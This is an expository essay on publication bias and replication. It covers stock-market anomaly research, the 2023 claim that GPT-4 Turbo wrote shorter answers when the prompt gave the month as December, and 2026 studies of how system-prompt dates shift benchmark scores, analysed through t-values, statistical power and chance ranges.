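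A calendar effect is easier to believe when its proposed mechanism also predicts other patterns. In *The Year-End Toll*, Shin (2026) studied the interest rates implied by the prices of American share-index options. Banks report their balance sheets on December 31, so holding a position past that date may cost them more. Shin compared contracts priced on the same day and found that the gap between option and Treasury prices jumps by 2 to 3 hundredths of a percentage point once a contract's maturity crosses December 31. The jump survived placebo tests at quarter-ends and appeared in a separate dataset of option rates. It also grew in the mid-2010s, when regulators were tightening the rules on large banks' balance sheets, and a related measure from government bonds rose around the same time. Shin does not claim that the regulations caused the change.

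## How much of the stock-anomaly literature was publication bias

Calendar rules are about when to hold shares, but most research on stock-market anomalies is about which shares to hold. Researchers have published hundreds of signals that seem to predict which shares will do better, such as a company's size or its recent returns. Critics suspected that many of these were chance findings. Finance researchers have since tried to measure publication bias, and for a while their answers seemed impossible to reconcile.

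Researchers test most of these signals in the same basic way. They rank shares by the signal, buy those at one end, short those at the other, and record the monthly return of this long-short portfolio. The t-value is the average return divided by its standard error. A t-value of 1.96 corresponds to a p-value of 0.05, and a t-value of 3.0 to 0.003.

### Calls for a higher threshold

*… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns* (Harvey, Liu and Zhu, 2016) lists 316 signals from 313 papers. Researchers published about one new signal a year in the 1980s and about 18 a year by 2012. When all 316 signals are treated as one family of comparisons, Bonferroni's rule raises the t-statistic threshold from 1.96 to 3.78. A strict version of the Benjamini-Hochberg rule gives 2.78 for an FDR of 5% and 3.39 for 1%. This version is valid under any dependence between tests, but it divides every p-value cutoff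 by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. That sum is about six for 300 tests.

These thresholds account only for published tests. From the distribution of published t-values, Harvey and colleagues estimated that 71% of the signals researchers had tried were missing from their list, which raised the 2.78 threshold to 3.18. They recommended requiring a t-value above 3.0 for new signals, with a somewhat lower threshold for those derived from theory, and concluded that most claimed findings in financial economics are probably false.

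Hou, Xue and Zhang (2020), in *Replicating Anomalies*, seemed to confirm this. They constructed 452 anomalies and found that 65% had a t-value below 1.96 and 82% below 2.78. In an earlier draft, they had called the literature "infested with widespread p-hacking", a phrase missing from the published abstract. *Replicating and Digesting Anomalies in the Chinese A-share Market* applies a similar procedure and finds no significant return for 83% of 469 signals.

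### What there was to replicate

Chen and Zimmermann (2020), in *Open Source Cross-Sectional Asset Pricing*, recorded the findings reported in the original papers and rebuilt 319 signals, following the original methods as closely as they could. The original papers had clearly shown a significant long-short return for 161 of these signals, and 158 of the 161 again had t-values above 1.96 in the reproduction. The new t-values were also close in size to the original ones.

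Hou and colleagues had derived their 452 anomalies from only 240 signals, mostly by varying how often the investor updates the portfolio. The original authors had shown clear significance for 118 of the 240. Chen and Zimmermann divide 118 by 452 to get their figure of about 26%. This is a little unfair, because it counts each signal once in the numerator and often several times in the denominator. Counted by signal, the share is 49%, so about half of the signals still had no clear result to replicate. For example, Hou and colleagues listed a measure called failure probability as an influential anomaly that failed to replicate, but its original authors had never reported a significant raw long-short return for it.

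Tiny companies explain part of the remaining disagreement. They make up about 61% of listed companies but only 3% of total market value. Many of the original studies gave every company equal weight, whereas Hou and colleagues weighted companies by their value. When they used equal weights and the original sample periods, the failure rate dropped from 65% to 43%. Their stricter test makes sense for investors, who can't put much money into tiny companies. But a signal that works only for tiny companies may still be real, so failing this test isn't evidence of publication bias.

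A failed replication can also result from the replicator's mistake. Chen and Zimmermann at first failed to reproduce coskewness, a well-known signal, and then found an error in their own code.

### Why published effects are too large

Reproducing a result from the same data can reveal mistakes but not luck, because the same lucky data will give the same answer again. Chen and Zimmermann (2022), in *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research*, separate the two with a simple decomposition:

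reported effect = true effect + author error + sampling error

Author error covers mistakes, whether deliberate or not, and sampling error is chance variation in the data. Both might average zero across all studies but not across published ones, because a study is more likely to be published when its errors make the effect look larger. Since the reproduced t-values match the originals, Chen and Zimmermann conclude that author error is close to zero on average, which leaves sampling error as the source of any bias.

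Suppose researchers test 300 signals. The true return is zero for 100 of them, 0.30% a month for another 100, and 0.60% a month for the rest. The standard error is 0.20 points, and for simplicity, each measured return is exactly that far above or below the true return. Journals publish any signal with a measured return of at least 0.40%, which is a t-value of 2.

| Number of signals | True return (%) | Sampling error | Measured return (%) | Published |
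|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.00 | −0.20 | −0.20 | No |
| 50 | 0.00 | +0.20 | 0.20 | No |
| 50 | 0.30 | −0.20 | 0.10 | No |
| 50 | 0.30 | +0.20 | 0.50 | Yes |
| 50 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.40 | Yes |
| 50 | 0.60 | +0.20 | 0.80 | Yes |

The published signals have an average measured return of 0.57% and an average true return of 0.50%. Measurement errors cancel across all 300 signals, but among the published ones, errors that raise the measured return are twice as common as errors that lower it. Publication bias therefore accounts for about 12% of the published returns, even though every published signal in this example is real.

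How much to reduce a published return depends on how much the true returns vary compared with the noise. If the true returns had been 0, 0.12% and 0.24%, only the lucky half of the 0.24% group would have been published. Their measured return would have been 0.44%, and readers would have needed to reduce it by 45% to get the true return.

### How shrinkage corrects the estimate

Shrinkage means moving an estimate toward zero to allow for this kind of luck. In Chen and Zimmermann's simplest model, each signal has a true t-value, which is its true return divided by the standard error. These true values follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and chance adds an error with a standard deviation of 1. The best estimate of the true value is then

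corrected t-value = (1 − 1/(1 + σ²)) × reported t-value

If σ is zero, every signal is noise and the corrected value is always zero. If σ is 1, a reported t-value of 3 shrinks to 1.5, and if σ is 3, it shrinks only to 2.7. The formula doesn't need a separate term for publication as long as journals select only on the reported t-value, because publication then adds no information beyond that value.

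Chen and Zimmermann estimated σ from the t-values of 207 reproduced signals. They also report t-values for 18,113 strategies that Sterling Yan and Lingling Zheng generated mechanically from accounting data, with no selection for publication.

| t-value above | Published signals | Mechanically generated strategies | Expected if no signal worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 183 of 207 | 30% | 4.6% |
| 3 | 121 of 207 | 16% | 0.27% |
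| 4 | 74 of 207 | 8.4% | 0.006% |
| 5 | 48 of 207 | 4.6% | 0.00006% |

Of the 183 published signals with t-values above 2, 40% have t-values above 4. Under the model, that share would be about one in 700 if σ were zero, 10% if σ were 1.5, and 39% if σ were 3. Chen and Zimmermann estimate σ at about 3, which implies that the average published t-value is only about 10% too large.

More elaborate models produce similar estimates. In *Publication Bias and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns* (2018), Chen and Zimmermann estimated the bias at 12% for 156 portfolios. They later calculated that Harvey and colleagues' own model implies a bias of 13%. Their overall range is 10 to 15%.

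An evaluator with a complete log can estimate σ more directly, because she also has the results that nobody would publish. If her tests are independent, σ² is roughly the variance of all her t-values minus 1. For example, if the variance across 200 contexts is 1.25, then σ² is about 0.25, and the formula shrinks a t-value of 3.5 to 0.7. But this assumes that the true effects follow a normal distribution. If 199 contexts have no effect and one contains a planted trigger, the formula will wrongly shrink the trigger's t-value along with the noise.

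### Insignificant and false are different

Such a small bias is hard to reconcile with the claim that most findings are false. Harvey and colleagues based that claim on 296 published significant signals, of which 158 failed Bonferroni's rule, 142 failed Holm's, and 80 failed the strict FDR rule at 5%. They called the failures likely false discoveries.

Chen (2021) objects in *Most claimed statistical findings in cross-sectional return predictability are likely true* that these are counts of insignificant findings, which are not necessarily false. Bonferroni's rule guards against false findings above its threshold, but it doesn't estimate how many findings below the threshold are false. In the earlier search through 200 contexts, eight of the ten real effects failed Bonferroni's rule.

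Chen simulated the model that Harvey and colleagues had fitted to their data, so he could see which signals were truly null, which is impossible in real data. A threshold of 2.27 produced 305 findings, 13 of them false, while a threshold of 2.95 produced 210, 2 of them false. Raising the threshold removed 11 false findings and 84 true ones. With the ordinary threshold of about 2, 9% of findings were false.

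That 9% depends on the assumed number of unpublished results. Harvey and colleagues assumed in their main estimate that half of the results with t-values between 1.96 and 2.57 were missing. When they assumed two thirds, the estimated share of null signals among all signals tried rose from 44% to 72%, and the threshold for an FDR of 5% rose from 2.27 to 2.76. The share of false findings among results with t-values above 2 would then be higher than 9%.

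Chen also derives a limit that needs no such model. At the 0.05 threshold, false findings can't make up much more than 5% of all tests, so

false share of findings ≤ 0.05 / share of tests that are significant

In a mechanical search through 29,000 accounting signals, 33% were significant, so at most 15% of those findings were false. Taking into account the number of t-values near zero, which would be much larger if most signals were null, lowers the limit to 9%. Chen applies these limits to published research by assuming that researchers with theories find real signals at least as often as a blind search does.

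His results are less reassuring for large companies. When he weighted companies by value, only 11% of the mined signals were significant, which puts the simple limit at 47% and the refined one at 41%. Adjusting returns for common sources of risk lowers the refined limit to between 20% and 31%. Most findings would still be true, but this is much weaker support than the headline figure of 91%.

An evaluator can calculate the simple limit from her log. In the example with 200 contexts, the expected limit is about 57% with 10 real effects and 87% with 2, close to the true shares of 54% and 86%. So the number of significant results roughly indicates how far to trust them, though the estimate is noisy in a single search of this size and requires valid p-values.

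A threshold of 3.0 can still be a sensible rule for accepting new claims, especially when a false one would be costly.

### Returns after the original sample

New data provide a more direct test. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 signals from 80 studies through three periods: the original sample, the time between the end of the sample and publication (56 months on average), and the time after publication.

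The average return was 0.58% a month in the original samples, 26% lower than that between the end of the sample and publication, and 58% lower after publication. The 26% decline is an upper limit on selection bias, since some investors will have read drafts and started trading on them. But Chen and Zimmermann put its standard error at about 10 percentage points, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no bias to 46%.

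McLean and Pontiff attribute the further decline to investors who read the papers and traded on the signals. Several other findings support this explanation:

- After publication, trading increased in the shares that each signal selects, and short sellers shifted toward the shares that it marks as likely to do badly.
- Returns after publication remained higher for signals that rely on shares that are expensive or risky to trade.
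- Trading became cheaper over the years, which could have weakened all signals at once. But when McLean and Pontiff compared signals within the same month, returns were still 53% lower after publication.

The timing of the decline also suggests that publication bias explains only part of it. A signal's return in one month barely predicts its return a few months later, so returns that were due to luck should disappear as soon as the original sample ends. In Chen and Zimmermann's larger dataset, returns instead declined gradually, by about 25% after three years, 40% after five and 50% after ten. They attribute about 12 percentage points of that 50% decline to publication bias and the rest to real changes in returns.

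McLean and Pontiff could not properly reproduce 12 of the 97 signals, but their main estimate includes all 97, and leaving out the 12 changes the declines only to 28% and 59%. Harvey and colleagues wrote that the 12 had been dropped, and suspected for that reason that the true decline was larger.

There is better evidence that overfitting, meaning tuning a signal to chance features of its sample, plays some part. *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, from the investment firm CFM, relates the decline in each signal's risk-adjusted return to facts known at publication. The publication year explains 30% of the variation, which could reflect either more trading or more overfitting. But the number of operations needed to calculate the signal also helps explain the decline, which points to forking paths because complicated signals have more choices to tune.

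Returns are also about half as large in data from before the original samples, when nobody could have been trading on the papers. Juhani Linnainmaa and Michael Roberts see this as a sign of data snooping. Chen and Zimmermann reply that markets were different then. Selection bias should cause the same shortfall before the sample as after it, so if it explains a shortfall of at most about 26% after the sample, it can't explain one of 50% before it. This reply depends on how accurate the 26% figure is.

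### Published signals against mined ones

Researchers often argue that a good theory protects against chance findings. Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, tested this by comparing about 200 published signals with signals from a search that used no theory. They formed about 29,000 ratios from 242 accounting variables, dividing either one variable by another or the change in one by the earlier value of another. For each published signal, they selected the ratios with t-values above 2 in that signal's sample period.

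After the original samples ended, the published signals kept 53% of their returns and the mined ones kept 51%. Signals that researchers had explained as a reward for risk did no better than the mined ones, and perhaps slightly worse. In data from 1963 to 1980 alone, the strongest ratios the search found involved investment, debt issues, share issues and inventories, and researchers published several of these ideas decades later.

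Whether searching without a hypothesis is safe depends on the data. Here, about a third of the mined ratios were significant, compared with the 5% expected by chance, so a ratio picked for its high t-value was usually real. If almost all of the ratios had been null, the same search would have produced mostly false findings. The comparison also suggests that a plausible explanation adds little to a finding's credibility, at least when researchers can choose the explanation after seeing the result.

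### Research on the whole market

Chen and Zimmermann do not extend their favorable verdict to research that tries to predict when the whole market will rise or fall. They looked at 21 predictors that the original papers had reported to work in real time, using only data available at each date. When Amit Goyal, Ivo Welch and Athanasse Zafirov re-examined these, only 10 still pointed in the same direction. Six were significant at the 5% level and none at 1%. Some of the differences come from different starting dates, and the evidence is much thinner than for individual shares, but Chen and Zimmermann consider it consistent with publication bias being a major problem in market-prediction research.

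Noise is one likely reason for the difference. In a long-short portfolio, gains on one side offset losses on the other when the whole market moves, so the signal's own return is easier to measure. An investor who moves in and out of the market is exposed to all of its swings and has only one market history to learn from.

Calendar rules such as avoiding Mondays are also attempts to time the whole market. McLean and Pontiff excluded such predictors, and Chen and colleagues place Sullivan, Timmermann and White's calendar study in the same category. The estimate of 10 to 15% therefore doesn't apply to calendar rules, and their bias is probably larger. The January effect in small companies is a partial exception, because it is a difference between the returns of small and large companies in the same month.

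## Whether GPT-4 Turbo wrote less in December

Anyone who can pay for the queries can test a claim about a language model on new data the same day, whereas testing a stock signal on new data means waiting years for new returns. On December 11, 2023, Rob Lynch, head of product at the legal-data company UniCourt, reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo wrote shorter answers when the prompt gave the month as December instead of May. By the next day, Ian Arawjo, a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, had tried twice to reproduce the result and failed both times.

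### The complaints and the hypothesis

Users had complained for weeks that ChatGPT had become lazy. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, said the system could still carry out tasks but pushed users to do the work themselves, CIO Dive reported. OpenAI (2023) replied on December 8 that it had not updated the model since November 11 and that the change wasn't intentional. The company added that responses to only some prompts might have got worse, which would make the problem hard to detect.

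ChatGPT's system prompt, the hidden instructions placed before a user's message, included the current date. One reply to OpenAI's post suggested that a model imitating people might be less useful in winter, since about 90% of people live in the northern hemisphere. Science Times (2023) reported that another user, Mike Swoopskee, thought the model might have learned that people slow down in December and put off bigger projects until the new year. People called this the winter break hypothesis. Matei Zaharia, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told CIO Dive that the idea was "a little surprising" but possible, because training texts from December might be less detailed than those from May.

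The complaints had other possible explanations. OpenAI had announced GPT-4 Turbo on November 6, so users were trying a new model as winter approached. According to the reply about the northern hemisphere, people may also find it hard to judge how well such a complex system is working. In another reply, someone asked whether users' expectations had risen.

### Lynch's test

Lynch used the API to write two system prompts, one giving the month as May and the other as December, and followed each with the same request for machine-learning code that used no libraries. According to his post, which Willison (2023) copied to his own blog, he collected 477 completions for each month. They averaged 4,298 characters for May and 4,086 for December, a gap of about 5%. A t-test of the gap gave a p-value below 2.28 × 10⁻⁷.

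Lynch's post doesn't include the standard deviation of the lengths, but it follows from his other figures if the p-value was close to that limit:

1. With samples of this size, a two-sided p-value of 2.28 × 10⁻⁷ corresponds to a t-value of about 5.2.
2. The standard error of the gap is therefore 212 / 5.2, or about 41 characters.
3. For two groups of n completions, the standard error is the standard deviation × √(2/n). With n = 477, the standard deviation is about 630 characters.

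The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 130 to 290 characters.

Even a small difference can be far too large for chance to explain if the sample is big enough. Zaharia thought this difference was small enough that it "could well just be due to chance", but Lynch's p-value would pass a Bonferroni correction for more than 200,000 tests, so even a long unreported search could hardly account for it.

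That reasoning assumes that only the month differed between the two groups. Lynch doesn't say in his post whether he alternated between May and December or finished one before starting the other. If he ran them in two batches, a change on OpenAI's servers in between could look like an effect of the month, and this couldn't be detected from the p-value.

### How much the replications could detect

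Arawjo's first attempt used 80 completions per month. Ximalaya Technology Team's *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?*, which describes the attempt without naming him, gives a t-test p-value of about 0.089. On December 12, Arawjo posted that he still couldn't reproduce the effect "at N=240", and concluded that ChatGPT had no "seasonal affective disorder".

How much these failures count against Lynch depends on their power. If the true gap is D and its standard error is SE, then

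power ≈ Φ(D / SE − 1.96)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With 80 completions per month and a standard deviation of 630, SE is 630 × √(2/80), or about 100 characters. A true gap of 212 then lies 2.13 standard errors from zero, only slightly beyond the 1.96 needed for significance, so the power is Φ(0.17), or about 57%.

Arawjo didn't specify whether 240 was the number for each month or for both together. The first reading is perhaps more natural, because he was answering Lynch, who had used N for each month. The table includes 120 per month as well, in case 240 was the total. It also shows the power for a gap half as large, because the first reported size of an effect is often too large.

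| Completions per month | Standard error (characters) | Power for a gap of 212 | Power for a gap of 106 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 | 57% | 19% |
| 120 | 81 | 74% | 26% |
| 240 | 58 | 96% | 45% |

The first replication is very weak evidence against Lynch. Even if his estimate was right, an experiment of that size would miss the effect 43% of the time. If Arawjo's completions varied as much as Lynch's, a p-value of 0.089 implies a measured gap of about 170 characters. The Ximalaya summary doesn't give the direction of the gap. If the December completions were shorter, the "failed" replication's result was close to Lynch's.

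The second replication could provide much stronger evidence. With 240 completions per month, a nonsignificant result is about 23 times as likely if there is no effect as if the gap is 212 characters. With 120 per month, it is less than four times as likely. Neither version had much chance of detecting a gap of 106 characters.

Even a sample of 240 per month would not cancel Lynch's result, because his sample was twice as large. If Arawjo had measured a gap of exactly zero, combining the two experiments, weighted by precision, would still give a gap of about 140 characters, more than four standard errors from zero. But the two measurements would then be three standard errors apart, which is hard to explain by chance. A difference between the setups, such as another temperature setting or a change on the servers, would be a more likely explanation. So the null result gives some reason to doubt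 that Lynch's gap was stable, but it doesn't establish that the gap was zero.

An evaluator planning a replication can solve the formula for sample size. For 80% power, she needs about 140 completions per month if the true gap is 212 characters. Planning for about 360 is safer, because that gives the same power even if the gap is only 132 characters, the lower end of Lynch's confidence interval.

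### The objection about normality

Arawjo offered a reason for the disagreement. A Shapiro-Wilk test, which checks whether data could have come from a normal distribution, had rejected normality for the lengths of his completions, so he concluded that he could not use a t-test to compare their averages.

This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the t-test only needs the averages to be roughly normal, and averages of hundreds of completions usually are, even when the individual lengths are not. The skewness of an average, a measure of how lopsided its distribution is, shrinks with the square root of the sample size. The exponential distribution has a skewness of 2, but averages of 240 draws from it have a skewness of only 0.13. Most of that cancels when a tester subtracts one average from another, if both come from the same number of draws and similar distributions. Extremely long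 replies could still distort the test, but GPT-4 Turbo had a maximum reply length.

The normal approximation is less accurate far out in the tails, so 2.28 × 10⁻⁷ is only a rough figure. The true value might be several times larger and still be tiny. Non-normality can't explain the disagreement, since Arawjo's first replication also used a t-test.

van der Watt (2023), in *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?*, adds that Arawjo also ran a test suited to such data and found no difference. He doesn't name it, but the usual choice is the Mann-Whitney test, which compares ranks instead of averages. If every December completion was about 5% shorter, this test would have nearly the same power as a t-test. But the averages would differ by about the same amount if one December completion in ten was half as long and the rest were normal. With 240 completions per month, a Mann-Whitney test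 would then find the effect only about half the time. A histogram of the lengths would distinguish the two cases, and the second is closer to what users were complaining about.

### What the small p-value could not settle

Lynch's 954 completions all answered one prompt, so they are evidence only about that prompt. They can't rule out that switching from May to December shifts the average length by an amount that varies between coding tasks, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 300 characters. The month would then have no average effect across tasks. Yet on about one task in four, the December completions would be at least 212 characters shorter on average, and a gap that large would usually be highly significant with 477 completions per month.

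He also compared only May and December, one of 66 possible pairs of months. Correcting for all 66 would raise his p-value only to about 0.000015, but two months can't show which of them is unusual. Completions might have been just as short for March or October, with May the exception. The explanations people gave also predict different patterns across the year. If the cause was winter gloom, completions should be short in January and February too, whereas if it was the holidays, length should recover in the new year.

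Testing this would have been affordable. According to the Ximalaya summary, Lynch's test cost about $28, or 3 cents per completion. For about $170, he could have run 20 coding tasks with each of the twelve months, collecting 24 completions per combination. That would have given him about as many completions per month as he collected, but spread over 20 prompts.

Lynch tested one version of one model through the API, while the complaints were about ChatGPT, where OpenAI wrote the system prompt. Character counts are also a rough measure of laziness, because shorter code can be better and a long completion can still leave the hard part to the user. According to SlashGear's *Here Is The Reason Behind ChatGPT's Lazy Responses*, Arawjo said the gap between the months was too small for users to notice. If so, the month could have affected length without causing the complaints.

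The hypothesis came from those complaints, so they can't also count as evidence for it. Lynch's completions were new data, so they don't have this problem. He did have some choices in his analysis, such as which month to compare with December and whether to count characters or tokens, but a few such choices could not produce a p-value this small.

### Press coverage and later evidence

Lynch had asked whether others could reproduce his result, but some news sites presented the claim as more certain. Saleem, in *A Statistically Significant Test Proves That OpenAI’s GPT-4 Turbo is Particularly Lazy*, presented the result as proof and didn't mention Arawjo. He also reported the averages as 4,298 and 4,086 tokens instead of characters. GPT-4 Turbo could write at most 4,096 tokens in one reply, so an average of 4,298 was impossible.

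TechRadar's *AI might take a ‘winter break’* was more careful, calling the test "just one piece of evidence". It mentioned one successful reproduction, without a name or figures, and left out the failed ones. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* described the hypothesis as "not proven" but also omitted Arawjo. The earliest stories may have appeared before his posts, which came only a day after Lynch's.

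Other outlets did cover the disagreement. Science Times and van der Watt both reported that Arawjo failed to reproduce the effect and objected to the t-test, and CIO Dive noted that some users had trouble reproducing it. None of the three discussed whether the replications were large enough to detect the effect, so readers couldn't tell how strongly the nonsignificant result counted against the significant one.

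The claim also became broader as people retold it. Lynch had tested only May, but a speaker on a podcast that month, Stack Overflow's *Can an AI get depressed* (2023), described answers as longer in "May or June or July", while warning that the story was "not confirmed".

At the end of the year, Willison (2023) answered the December question with "maybe" in *Stuff we figured out about AI in 2023*. That still seems about right. Lynch probably did measure a real difference between his two sets of completions, but the evidence that GPT-4 Turbo generally wrote less in December is weak.

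In February 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-4 should now be much less lazy (Nagpaul, *Sam Altman says ChatGPT 'should now be much less lazy!'*, 2024). If GPT-4 did improve then, either a change to the model or the date moving past the holidays could explain it. Later experiments on dates, including *Dating the Model* (2026) and *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026), used other models and measured benchmark scores, so they can't show whether Lynch's result would have held up.

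## Whether the date in the system prompt changes benchmark scores

Lynch compared two months on a single coding task. In 2026 two research groups ran whole benchmarks under many dates, using open models whose other settings they could hold fixed. They published their results in *Dating the Model* in September and *The Date You Didn't Set* in November.

A chat template, the code that turns a conversation into the model's input, often adds the current date to the system prompt, so many models receive a date that no one chose. *The Date You Didn't Set* examined eleven widely used evaluation programs and leaderboards and found that none fixes this date by default. None of 16 conference papers that ran models with such templates stated the date. An evaluator who repeats a test a week later may therefore unknowingly send a different prompt.

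The two papers appear to disagree. *Dating the Model* reports gaps between the best and worst date of up to about 6 percentage points on multiple-choice tests. The gaps average 7.75 points on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and 4.81 points on HumanEval. In the November paper, no date from 2024 to 2026 caused a statistically significant drop in any model's accuracy after correction.

| | *Dating the Model* | *The Date You Didn't Set* |
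|---|---|---|
| Models | Nine open models, 4 to 120 billion parameters | Six open models, 3 to 24 billion parameters |
| Dates | Every day of 2024 | A 2026 baseline, eight random dates from 2024–2026, and the six most disruptive of 1,096 |
| Benchmarks | MMLU, GPQA and ARC-Challenge (multiple choice), GSM8K, HumanEval, translation | Four MMLU subjects, GSM8K, HumanEval, IFEval (following instructions) |
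| Decoding | Most probable option for multiple choice; otherwise default temperature with a fixed random seed | Always the most probable token |
| Tests on accuracy | Correlations between dates and scores, but no significance tests | Exact McNemar tests with Bonferroni corrections |

Both groups checked that repeating a date reproduced the same output, so any difference between two dates on the same questions is caused by the date. The better date may not be better on other questions, however. Changing the date slightly changes the model's token probabilities, which can flip an answer the model was unsure of. On MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B had an average confidence of 84% on questions it answered the same way all year and 42% on the others. If such flips correct answers as often as they introduce errors, no date is better than another, but the scores will still differ.

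### Why the best date always beats the worst

Suppose an evaluator tests 12 dates and none of them affects the score. The highest and lowest scores will usually still differ by chance. If the scores are normally distributed, the average gap is 3.26 standard errors, according to *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026). The gap grows slowly as the evaluator adds dates. SAS's *The asymptotic expected value of the range for normal data* gives the exact average as 5.02 standard errors for 100 scores and 6.48 for 1,000.

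The size of a standard error depends on how often answers flip. Let c be the churn, meaning the share of questions that are right under one date and wrong under the other. If each flip is equally likely to go either way, the difference between two dates' scores has a variance of c/N, where N is the number of questions. Each date contributes half of that, so

expected gap ≈ d × √(c / 2N)

where d is the expected range in standard errors, such as 3.26 for 12 dates.

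If a model is right on 70% of 1,000 questions and its answers under different dates are independent, two dates will disagree on 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of questions. The standard error is then 1.45 points and the expected gap is 4.7 points. But a model usually gives the same answer to the same question. If two dates disagree on only 8% of questions, the standard error falls to 0.63 points and the expected gap to 2.1 points.

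The lower figure is more realistic. Wang's rule of thumb implies a churn of about 21% between two different models at this accuracy, and a single model should disagree with itself less than that when only the date changes. *The Date You Didn't Set* measured churn between dates directly and found a median of 6.6% across 24 cells, each a combination of model and benchmark.

An evaluator who picks the best and worst dates after seeing the scores has to compare the gap between their scores with the gaps between best and worst that chance alone would produce. The Reality Check made a similar comparison for the best trading rule.

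Adding questions helps separate chance from a real effect, because the gap due to chance halves each time the number of questions quadruples, while a date that was truly better on average would keep its advantage. Messing (2026) likewise notes in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that error from the choice of one prompt wording does not shrink as the benchmark grows.

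### A year of dates

For 366 draws, one for each day of 2024, the formula in *Expressions for the First Two Moments of the Range* (2025) gives an expected gap of about 5.9 standard errors. The number of questions is harder to establish. *Dating the Model* lists the full datasets, with 14,042 questions for MMLU and 1,319 for GSM8K, but its results suggest that the researchers used subsets of about 285 and 132 questions. Seven of its nine MMLU gaps are whole multiples of 1/285, and eight of its nine GSM8K gaps are whole multiples of 1/132. The HumanEval gaps fit the full 164 problems, and most of the GPQA gaps fit the full 198.

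The table uses these sizes. The fourth column shows the expected gap at the November paper's median churn of 6.6%, and the last column shows the churn at which chance alone would produce the reported gap.

| Benchmark | Likely number of questions | Average reported gap (points) | Chance gap at 6.6% churn (points) | Churn needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 285 | 2.30 | 6.3 | 0.9% |
| GPQA | 198 | 3.80 | 7.6 | 1.7% |
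| GSM8K | 132 | 7.75 | 9.3 | 4.6% |
| HumanEval | 164 | 4.81 | 8.3 | 2.2% |

All four reported gaps are smaller than the chance gap. The 6.6% is probably too high for the multiple-choice tests, where the researchers read a single answer token, so outputs have less text in which to diverge. *Dating the Model* doesn't report its own churn, so the last column is the better guide, and none of the figures in that column is surprisingly high.

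This calculation assumes that the researchers did not use all of MMLU and GSM8K. If they did, the churn needed on each would be above 40%, which is impossible for models this accurate, so the gaps would have to be real. The calculation also treats the 366 dates as independent. If every date in a month gave the same answers, there would be only 12 independent draws, and the churn needed on GSM8K would rise to 15%. The number of independent draws is probably between 12 and 366, since changing the date by one day flips fewer answers than changing it at random but still flips many.

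The paper also reports the standard deviation of accuracy across dates, which does not depend on the number of dates tested. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, it was 0.78% of the average, or about half a point. The gap between the model's best and worst dates was 2.11 points, or about four standard deviations. That is less than the 5.9 standard deviations expected from 366 independent draws, so neither extreme stands out.

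Sampling noise may also explain the GSM8K and HumanEval gaps. The researchers sampled at the model's default temperature with a fixed random seed. Once a new date changes one token of the answer, the same random numbers apply to different text, so the rest of the answer is effectively a fresh sample. Changing the seed might therefore produce gaps just as large. Running 366 seeds under a single date would show whether it does, but the paper reports no such control.

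*Dating the Model* provides the strongest evidence that no date is generally better or worse than others. If some dates were better, they would tend to help on several benchmarks or for several models. The researchers compared each model's multiple-choice scores across pairs of datasets, and different models' scores on the same dataset. In both comparisons, a date moved the two scores in the same direction only 51% of the time, when chance would give 50%. They conclude that the date acts as noise specific to each model and dataset.

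The third check was for a trend over the year. The median correlation between date and accuracy was 0.02, but the 27 correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.53. A correlation of 0.53 would be about ten standard errors from zero if all 366 dates were independent, but less than two if only the 12 months were, which is unremarkable for the largest of 27. A test that allowed for similarity between neighboring dates could settle whether a few models have a seasonal trend.

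The researchers also tested GPT-5.1, a commercial model, on seven consecutive days in December 2025. Its scores on GPQA varied by up to 4 points. Two runs on the same day always gave the same score, which is good evidence that run-to-run noise did not cause the differences between days. But OpenAI inserts the date itself, so the researchers could test each date only on that day, and they could not rule out other changes on OpenAI's servers between days.

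### Fifteen dates and 96 questions

*The Date You Didn't Set* also reports best-to-worst gaps. Among plausible dates, meaning real dates from 2024 to 2026, the accuracy gap between the best and worst dates had a median of 6.2 points and a maximum of 24.0. The paper cites these figures as evidence that such dates "already swing accuracy". Each cell had 96 test questions and about 15 dates, for which d is 3.47. At the median churn of 6.6%, the gap expected from chance alone is 6.4 points, so chance is enough to explain the typical gap.

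Ordinary pairs of dates lead to the same conclusion. If flips are random, the average absolute difference between two scores should be about 0.8 × √(c/N), or 2.1 points here. The observed median was 2.3. SmolLM3, a small open model, had a churn of 20.5% on HumanEval, so the expected average difference was 3.7 points, and the observed figure was 3.5.

The two papers share some models and benchmarks, so one can predict the September gaps from the November ones by adjusting for the number of dates and questions.

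| Model and benchmark | November gap (points) | Predicted September gap | Actual September gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 6.2 | 9.0 | 9.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HumanEval | 3.1 | 4.1 | 7.32 |
| gpt-oss-20B, GSM8K | 4.2 | 6.0 | 12.88 |
| gpt-oss-20B, HumanEval | 5.2 | 6.7 | 7.32 |

Two predictions are close to the actual gaps, and two are only about half as large. A single gap is a noisy measurement, and random sampling probably increased the churn in the September experiment.

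The 24-point gap is much harder to attribute to chance. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B scored 49.0% on IFEval under one date and 72.9% under another, a net difference of 23 questions. No pair of dates in that cell produced different results on more than 32 questions, so the questions answered correctly under only one of these two dates must have split at least as unevenly as 27 to 4. That gives a p-value of at most 0.00003, which stays below 0.004 after a Bonferroni correction for the 105 pairs of dates in the cell. Correcting for every pair in all 24 cells could raise it to about 0.09, though Bonferroni is too strict here because the pairs overlap heavily.

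There is also a visible mechanism, as the number of responses with no final answer rose from 28 to 42 out of 96 under February 2, 2024, the worst of the shortlisted dates. The date may therefore have a real context effect on scores. The researchers' own tests could not establish this because they compared each date with a baseline that scored 61.5%, about halfway between the highest and lowest scores.

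### Two significant results in 192

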